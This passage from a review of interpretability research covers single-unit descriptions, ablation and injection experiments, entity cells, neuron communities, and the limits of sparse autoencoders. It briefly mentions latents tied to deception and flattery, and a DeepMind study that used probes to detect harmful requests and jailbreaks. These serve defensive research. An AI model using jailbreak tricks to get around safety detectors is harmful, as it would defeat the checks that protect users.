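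An example from their paper shows how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a unit is active only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as a unit for "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of this happening is about 0.5 per cent. A test that deliberately includes sentences with "2001" would reveal the mistake.

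Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of the full set contain the words "related to". The description "Mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues conclude that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are far behind current models. A better model could probably write more accurate descriptions, but it would still miss exceptions that don't appear in the excerpts it receives. Researchers have also partly turned away from describing single units. Knauer and colleagues noted in 2026 that Neuronpedia, the only other interactive tool of this kind they knew of, focuses on features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activity rather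 than on the model's own units.

Even a perfect description of a unit would be a claim about correlation. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the units as their descriptions suggest. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain units represent the year, giving them the values they have for the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. Across several tasks of this kind, changing the units that GPT-4's descriptions picked out usually had no more effect than changing randomly chosen units. Changing units whose activity correlated closely with the concept had much more effect, but only when hundreds were changed together. The researchers found no task in which changing one unit was enough.

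Removing a clearly selective unit can leave a network's performance intact. The list-recalling network of Bowers and colleagues had one unit for the letter X, with a selectivity gap of 0.86 over all 1,000 possible words. When they removed this unit, the network still recalled words containing X without error. The recording therefore shows that the unit is active only for words containing X, but not that its activity causes the network to recall the letter.

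## Experiments that switch single units off and on

To find out what a unit contributes, researchers change its activity while the network runs and compare the outputs. No one could have predicted from recordings alone that the list-recalling network would still work without its X unit.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a network needs a unit. The researcher sets the unit's activity to a neutral value, usually zero, and then runs the later layers. If the network now fails on questions about cats and on nothing else, the unit is necessary for answering those questions. Injection tests whether a unit's activity is sufficient to produce a response. The researcher gives the network an input without cats and sets the unit to the value it has when a cat is present. If the network responds as if there were a cat, the unit's activity is sufficient for that response.

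Switching units off or on one at a time can have no effect on an output, even when those units together determine it. Suppose three units each add 2 to a "cat" output when a cat is present, and the output switches on above 3. All three together give 6, and removing one leaves 4, so the output stays on and no single unit is necessary. One unit alone gives 2, so none is sufficient either. But any two are enough, and removing all three switches the output off.

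The value that replaces a unit's activity also matters. If a unit is rarely near zero, setting it to zero may make the network fail simply because the network has never received such activity. For this reason, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each unit's activity with the same unit's activity on a different input.

Setting units to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs can give different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried both on a small language model that had to choose between two capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected units reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity hardly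 varied between questions, typically by 0.12 around a level of about 2.5. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these units, and there was no sign that they carried anything specific to Paris. Many studies use random units as their only control, and that comparison alone would have suggested that the 12 units carried information about capitals.

### Why other units seem to compensate

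Removing an important unit may do little damage, even with a good replacement value. One reason is redundancy, as with the three cat units. Another is that units in later layers seem to compensate for the loss. Researchers have reported this "self-repair" several times, for example in attention heads that become active when the main heads for a task are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over. In their account, the later units were already working against the removed unit, and removing it also removes their opposition. They tested this on four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" units accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal in steps, which they describe by a number λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal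 activity, at λ = −1 it has the activity from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it does not favour either verdict. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution E followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the right verdict, and 0.5 once the core's signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who only compared the model before and after the ablation would think it had begun to compensate for the loss.

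Of 81 later units and directions that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these had a negative γ. That proportion would probably differ in an unselected sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. The lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. The evidence comes from true-or-false judgements and one well-studied grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, so other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

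A small drop in performance after ablation shows that the network can perform nearly as well without the unit, but the unit may have contributed more before its removal than the drop suggests.

### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made the first large comparison of selectivity and importance in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They removed units from three image networks and checked whether the most selective ones mattered most. They removed units by setting them to zero because setting them to their average did more damage in these networks, the reverse of what Yavuz found. Selectivity hardly predicted importance. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small colour photographs, where removing the more selective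 units tended to do less damage.

They measured selectivity with a version of the class-conditional mean score, which gave the misleading "Monarch" unit a score of 0.92. But a poor measure can't be the whole explanation, since the results were similar when they used mutual information.

A reply from the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. If a network that sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes can no longer recognise one of them at all, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The reply confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity predicts damage to particular classes reasonably well. This may overstate the link, since the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) puts the correlation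 between selectivity and the worst damage to any class at only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

Redundancy could explain part of this, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Other researchers removed many units together and found that selectivity was mildly useful. Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by training networks with a penalty on selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from their results that networks don't need to learn selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. But a network that could have been trained without a cat unit may still have one and depend on it.

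### Knowledge neurons and editing

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues searched a language model for "knowledge neurons", units tied to a single fact rather than a class, by comparing different wordings of the same fact. They then raised or lowered the candidate units' activity to see whether the model became more or less likely to express the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that a successful check of this kind doesn't show whether the same change would work elsewhere in the network, or whether it works better where the evidence for a fact's location is stronger. They tested this on whole layers instead of single units, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly.

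Researchers have used a method called causal tracing to locate a fact in a network. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activity at one point in the network, while everything before it remains noisy. If the probability rises to 0.46, restoring that point has recovered half of what the noise removed. They take the layers where restoring the activity helps most to be where the fact is located.

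Hase and colleagues then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, success should have risen with the tracing result. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1 per cent.

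This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success. When they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing results were related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

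Plaut and McClelland's distinction between the units that are active and the connections that hold the knowledge makes the result less strange. Causal tracing restores activity, whereas ROME changes weights. An edit can also work anywhere on the route from "Space Needle" to the answer, without finding and erasing the old fact, as long as it adds a strong enough signal for the new city.

### Entity cells

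Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct search for grandmother cells in language models in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", MLP units that each represent one person, place or other named thing. They searched seven models from five families, using 200 popular entities, from Barack Obama to *Toy Story*.

For each entity, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP unit at the last token of the name. They compared each unit's activity with its mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts, which gives a standardised value z. They then ranked the units by a stability score:

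S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score is highest for units that are strongly active whatever the phrase asks about. A unit with z-values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A unit with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9, so it scores 13. The highest-scoring unit became the candidate cell for that entity.

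In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99 per cent of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28, though nothing in the method forces them to be so early. The ranking also seems stable. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form shared a cell, as did the names for Paris in several languages. A version of the model further trained to follow instructions had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities.

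For the ablation test, the researchers multiplied a cell's activity by a number they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored recall with 1 as the model's normal performance and unfamiliar names as the baseline. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test, meaning that the model lost much of its recall for the matching entity without breaking down in general.

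In the injection test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the activity at X to an average over entities, then gave one cell a value based on its activity when the real name is present. A trial counted as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They report results for the 109 questions that the model answered correctly by this standard when given the real name.

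| What the model received at X | Success |
|---|---|
| Average over entities only | 1.8% |
| Average plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average plus the right cell | 63.3% |

Using a single unit worked for 41 of the 79 entities in these questions, and using up to five worked for only one more.

### How far the entity-cell claim holds

The comparison with another entity's cell is the best evidence in the study. A strong disturbance at X might make a model produce many different answers, but that would not explain why the right answer about Obama becomes more likely only when the disturbed cell is Obama's. The other results support weaker claims than the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest.

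Multiplying a cell's activity by −3 does more than remove it. An activity of 5 becomes −15, which sends the later layers a strong signal in the opposite direction. In the example of the three cat units, removing one left the output on, but changing that unit's contribution from 2 to −6 would bring the total to −2 and switch the output off. So a unit can pass this test even if the model would work just as well without it. The test shows that the cell can block recall of Obama, but not that recall depends on the cell.

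The injection test is also made easier in two ways. First, it starts from an average entity, so changing the cell only has to turn X into a particular one. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this is different from building the representation out of a single unit. Second, they tuned the strength of the injection, α, separately for each entity, choosing the best of nine options between 1 and 200. They set the cell to m + α(v − m), where m is its average value and v is its value when the name is present. At α = 1 the cell has its ordinary value for that entity. At α = 200 it is 200 times as far from the average, which never happens when the model reads text. They say the procedure may be optimistic and recommend repeating it with one fixed strength.

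The effects are much weaker in most other models. The last column of the table gives the share of all 200 entities whose cells passed both tests, with up to five units allowed in the injection.

| Model | Passed ablation | Also passed injection | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
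| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In OLMo, the ablation also reduced recall about the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave weaker results. Entity cells may therefore be partly a peculiarity of Qwen2.5, and nobody has explained why that model has more of them.

A grandmother cell must also represent nothing else. Suppressing the Obama cell did not affect the model's recall of facts about Trump, which rules out a general unit for American presidents, but one control entity can't rule out much more. If the Obama cell also served one in a hundred other entities, a control picked at random would miss this 99 times out of 100. The same sampling problem made human concept cells so hard to interpret, but it would be much easier to solve in a language model, because a researcher can suppress each cell and test the model on all the other entities. Yona and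 colleagues do not report such a test.

Their own list of cells shows that some serve more than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method records at the last token of the name, so these cells may respond to the word "Madrid" more than to the city. The last word isn't the only factor, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. Films such as *Cars* and *Up* raise a similar doubt. A phrase like "The origin of Cars" gives little indication that Cars is a film, so the cell it leads to could be for the word "cars" instead.

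The number of units also limits how many entities could have their own cell. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 MLP units, so if the model can identify more people, places and works than that, some have to share. A mixed system, with dedicated cells for a few hundred very popular entities and shared codes for the rest, would fit these results. Plaut and McClelland's toast example did not rule out such a system.

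### Small groups of units

Researchers may need to look for groups of units rather than single ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for groups in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which entity cells did badly. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the nearer noun, "managers", wrongly suggests "do". They scored every MLP unit by its estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units and set all the others to their averages. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. They counted a unit separately at each word position, so the number of distinct units may be smaller.

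Many researchers had given up on single units because they expected groups of them to be far larger than groups of learned features, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the first network's activity. Arora and colleagues found that the two kinds of group were about the same size. They think earlier comparisons were wrong to measure the MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Groups of hidden MLP units were about a hundred times smaller than groups of these outputs, and a better method of scoring the units closed the remaining gap with learned features.

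They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. From 257 high-scoring units they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" unit, in layer 23, changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", as if the model had stopped after the first step.

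Such a group may not be the model's only mechanism for the task. The AI company Goodfire reported that switching off 18 units in a larger model makes it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried similar riddles on three small models, copying in the activity of 12 units from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few units were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common each changed the preference. Activity from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

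Researchers usually choose a task and then look for the units involved in it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite order in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, noted which units mattered for each prediction, and grouped the units that repeatedly mattered together. They then worked out what each "community" was for.

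One of these communities, made up of six units in six different layers, makes the word after "an" start with a vowel. The researchers measured the effect of each intervention by the KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's probabilities for the next word stay the same and larger the more they change. Removing the six units gave a median of 4.99 on prompts that ended in "an". The researchers then kept those six, plus four units that matter for a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 units in the six MLP layers. The median was then only 0.053. This test of sufficiency covers only those six layers, because the rest of the model worked normally.

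In a real model, removing units one by one from this community produces the same pattern as with the three cat units. In these tests, all the other MLP units in the six layers were already off, except the four general ones.

| Units removed from the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
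| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest unit produces most of the community's effect when it is the only one left, but the others can replace it almost completely. Not every community can compensate for a lost unit this way. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

These communities cover only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Most communities do simple jobs, such as completing common phrases or making one word less likely. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training may produce dedicated units for frequent tasks that need an exact answer, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the rule for using "an" before a vowel is more likely to have its own units than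 the concept of Obama is.

### A handle is not a store

At least in Qwen2.5-7B, the Obama cell is what Hinton and colleagues called a "handle" on a concept, but this does not mean the model stores what it has learned about Obama there.

The cell's activity is a single number. It multiplies a fixed list of weights, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. Turning the number down makes the model worse at recalling his wife, his birthplace and his party. Because the cell can only add more or less of the same list, it can't set his wife and his birthplace independently. In a single trial case, Yona and colleagues tried to change only his wife's name and had to adjust a whole vector of activity at that layer. The separate facts must therefore depend on other weights, many of them probably in later layers that respond to what the cell adds. Yona and colleagues similarly call the cells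 "access points" to facts stored elsewhere.

The "say a capital" unit influences whether the model names a capital at all, but it works the same way for Texas and other states, so it can't be what makes the answer Austin. The editing experiments suggest that a single fact can be changed from many places in a network, since changing the weights of almost any layer in GPT-J was enough to replace it.

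A cell that gives access to information without containing it may be enough to connect a network to explicit rules. In the program with the record CHASE(cats, dogs), the symbol "cats" contains no information about cats, but it lets rules find and change the records that do. A symbol has to have the same effect wherever it occurs, at the strength the network normally uses. A stricter test than injection at up to 200 times the usual strength would be to take a sentence about Obama, lower his cell to its resting value, raise Trump's cell to its ordinary value, and check whether the model now answers about Trump. A symbol also has to stand for only one thing. If an engineer attached a rule about cities to the Madrid cell, the rule would sometimes be applied to a football club.

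## Learned features used in place of neurons

A unit that responds to both a city and a football club is a poor symbol for either. But the city and the club may still have separate directions in the activity of the whole layer. If concepts lie along directions, as the theory of superposition suggests, researchers should look for those directions and use them to explain the network.

Finding the direction for a concept is easy when someone has chosen the concept in advance. A researcher collects texts about cats and texts about other things, then fits a weighted sum of the units that separates the two. This sum, called a linear probe, gives a direction for cats but does not help find concepts the researcher did not think of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a layer's directions without labels or a list of concepts.

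### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual form. Let x be the list of numbers at one place in the model, such as the residual stream at one token. An encoder turns x into a longer list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

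ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the activity of one "latent", which is the autoencoder's own unit. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activity:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts both sets of weights to lower this quantity over hundreds of millions of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, so most latents stay at zero for any one token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of f. The learned directions together form a "dictionary", and researchers describe each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

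The pentagon of five features in two units shows the penalty's effect. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct the activity exactly whenever one feature is active. The first has four latents, one for each direction, positive and negative, along each unit's axis. To rebuild feature B, with the values 0.31 and 0.95, it needs two latents whose activity adds up to 1.26. The second has five latents, one along each feature's direction. When B is active, the readings are 1 along B, 0.31 along A and C, and −0.81 along D and E. The encoder multiplies each reading by 1.45, subtracts 0.45 and sets negative results to 0. This leaves B at 1 and the rest at 0, for a total of 1. Over all five features, the average total is 1.26 for the axis dictionary and 1 for the pentagon dictionary, so the penalty favours the true directions. However, when A and C are active together, this encoder still activates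 the latent for B instead of theirs.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents. Their best-known latent was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures. When they held it far above its normal level, the model claimed to be the bridge. Other latents responded to security flaws in code, to flattery and to deception. Shi and colleagues point out that these were selected successes, with strengths tuned by hand, and that Templeton and colleagues thought they had found only a tiny part of the model's features.

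### Splitting, absorption and hedging

The Golden Gate latent looks like a grandmother cell in the second network. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would have one latent for each of the model's concepts. But a latent, like a neuron, can respond to only some cases of a concept or to several different things.

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides a latent into narrower ones. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. The narrower latents could reflect finer distinctions the model makes, but splitting can also occur when the data contains no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which the data had exactly two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000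 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption happens when a latent for a general concept is inactive on certain cases because a more specific latent covers them. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and the word "short" with perpendicular unit vectors, w₁ and w₂. The activity for "sand" is then w₁ (leaving out anything specific to sand), and the activity for "short" is w₁ + w₂. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. In an absorbing dictionary, the S latent takes the dot product of the activity with w₁ − w₂, which for "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" latent compensates by contributing w₁ + w₂ to the reconstruction.

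| Dictionary | Word | S latent | "Short" latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | sand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obvious | short | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | sand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing | short | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the absorbing one has a smaller penalty. The two directions don't overlap, so the way the autoencoder is trained can alone cause absorption, without superposition. The example adapts a derivation by David Chanin and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review.

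Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A latent that was generally good at detecting words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered a measure of the model's preference for the right first letter by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they took only the "begins with S" direction out of the "short" latent. Someone who relied on the S latent's description to detect S words would have missed "short".

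Across many dictionaries, the mean absorption rate reached about 0.35, and it was higher in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active at once. Shi and colleagues note, however, that this figure depends on three thresholds set by hand, has no estimate of false positives and comes only from first-letter spelling. The measure also counts absorption only when a single latent accounts for most of it.

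Absorption is often spread across several latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a dictionary in which the latent for initial S failed to activate on 682 tokens beginning with S. A latent for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which doesn't begin with S. They therefore see absorption as an overlap between two of the dictionary's own concepts, and doubt that a specific concept takes cases from a general one that contains it.

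Hedging is the opposite problem to splitting. A dictionary with too few latents can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together. For example, one latent might cover both thunder and rain. It is hard to know when this is a mistake, because the model itself may have merged them. In a comparison of over 200 dictionaries, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of dictionary, but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka autoencoder. This type has nested dictionaries, so a small set of latents has to reconstruct the activity before the rest refine it. The nesting imposes a hierarchy from general to specific, which the model may not have.

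### Concepts that no single latent holds

Some concepts can't have a latent of their own in a standard ReLU dictionary, however well it is trained. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. If a model arranged cold, warm and hot weather in that order along a line, a latent active for warm weather would also be active for either hot or cold weather. Two latents could identify warm weather together, one for "at least warm" and one for "at most warm", because only warm weather activates both.

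Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, treating a concept as a set of examples. They show that a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate its examples from all others. A group of latents that must all be active can isolate it only if no other example lies inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples, and some concepts fail even this condition.

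They then tested trained dictionaries on 15 concepts: ten kinds of image and five levels of star rating from reviews. The score was higher when the latents covered more of a concept's examples and included fewer other examples. With ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a combination of latents. When Top-K dictionaries were also allowed, a single Top-K latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. But even a single Top-K latent is less simple than it seems, because it is active only when its value is among the k largest, so its meaning also depends on the values of the other latents.

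For letters in Gemma-2-2B, the match was much worse. Zhang and colleagues took 36 dictionaries and, for each letter, picked the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these latents matched their letter. The latent for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents generally seemed to track a letter near the start of a token. A reader could therefore accept a description like "begins with B" because it is nearly right, even though it is wrong.

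The grandmother-cell problem therefore returns with learned features, since a latent may be part of the code for several concepts and a concept may need several latents. The dictionary can still be easier to read than the model's own units, but the difference is one of degree and may be smaller than many researchers assumed. Arora and colleagues needed no more MLP units than learned features to account for a model's choice of verb.

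### Whether the features are canonical

An engineer who wants to attach a rule to a feature needs to be able to find the same feature again. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones). They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and each had roughly 40 active at a time regardless of its size.

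The test for completeness was to insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If inserting a latent improved the reconstruction, it had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. One such latent, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768 latents. Inserting latents that resembled existing ones made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

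To test whether latents are atomic, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The sparsity penalty can explain why latents combine concepts. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents uses two to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, with a latent for each combination, uses only one. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent when the dictionary is large enough, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

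This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply approach a final list of features. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 Small itself, because the breakdown accounts for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and nobody tested whether the model uses the components of the Einstein feature separately.

The evidence for uniqueness was stronger. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starts, 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart within about 45 degrees in the other. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues review later work suggesting that the latents that fail to reappear matter less to the model's predictions. These latents mostly respond to rare surface details and tend to fall within the same low-dimensional regions in every run, so different runs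 may represent the same information along different axes.

A dictionary can reconstruct activity well even when training has found mostly wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activity created from known features. In a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, dictionaries explained 71 per cent of the variation but recovered at most 9 per cent of the features. Other types of autoencoder recovered up to 43 per cent, and one recovered nearly all the features when every feature was active equally often. Because recovery depended on the type of autoencoder and on how often features were active, the 9 per cent is not an estimate for real models.

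Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, these autoencoders scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. This resembles the finding that people saw patterns in random directions in BERT as readily as in its neurons. On some other tests, trained dictionaries do clearly better than random baselines. In a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for detecting facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries of an untrained model. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so most of the information the dictionaries missed was present in the model.

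### Use in practice

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. They trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model comply with harmful requests, and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few latents to pick out harmful intent itself, whereas a linear probe on the full activity might rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

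Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the new material, and the best single latents did worse. Combinations of latents that were nearly perfect on familiar data also generalised less well. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations helped, but the probe still did better. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary had missed the concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single such concept. They made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and failures elsewhere to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour.

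The latents did help the team find a flaw in the data. An early detector relied on a latent for question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data probably helped the linear probe as well, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could also find such flaws with simpler methods. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong method to compare them with.

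Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, disagreed with part of the DeepMind team's reasoning. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a detector built from a few latents might not generalise better than a linear probe, in which case the experiment would show little about the dictionary's quality. A team member replied that a result slightly behind the probe would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggests the latents don't capture the right concepts.

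Marks sees more promise in tasks that lack the labelled examples a probe needs. For example, a classifier might guess people's professions from their biographies and rely partly on gender. A researcher can look through the latents it uses and switch off those that concern gender, without needing a dataset that separates gender from profession. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also works well in this case, so the task was easier than he had thought. He is content to treat sparse autoencoders as a form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms. The DeepMind team still recommends them for exploring unexplained behaviour. Neither use requires the latents to be canonical, but the researcher has to check each hypothesis by other means.

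### Features with more than one dimension

A dictionary assigns one direction to each latent, yet some features seem to need more than one. Shi and colleagues describe work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a rotation of about 51 degrees turns any day into the next. A model could then compute "the day after x" with the same rotation for every x. A list of seven latents, one for each day, would omit the order of the days and so hide this possibility.

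Engels and colleagues tested the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with questions that involve counting forward by days or months. Replacing only the activity within the circle had most of the effect of replacing the layer's entire activity. The circle therefore carries information the model uses, though this doesn't show that the model gets its answer by rotating the circle. In another study, compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, produced a similar circle, so the circle may be a by-product of superposition.

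Dictionaries tend to cover such a shape piece by piece. Usha Bhalla and colleagues found that latents in Llama 3.1 8B each responded to a stretch of a curve, and that adding latents kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number needed to span the space containing the curve. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. A correct description of one such latent covers only one part of the curve. To recover the rest, researchers have to find which latents belong together, and the angle between their directions is often a poor guide. For colours, days and temperatures, recording which latents were active at the same time was more informative.

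### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse autoencoder divides the model's activity x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e, so that x = x̂ + e, and its latents describe only x̂. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in activity, but its share of the model's behaviour could be higher or lower. In a 2026 report, Wes Gurnee and colleagues split the activity for a concept into a component with 6 to 7 per cent of the variation and a remainder with the rest. Replacing the small component with that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder. Even a small reconstruction error could therefore contain much, or very little, of the activity that affects the output.

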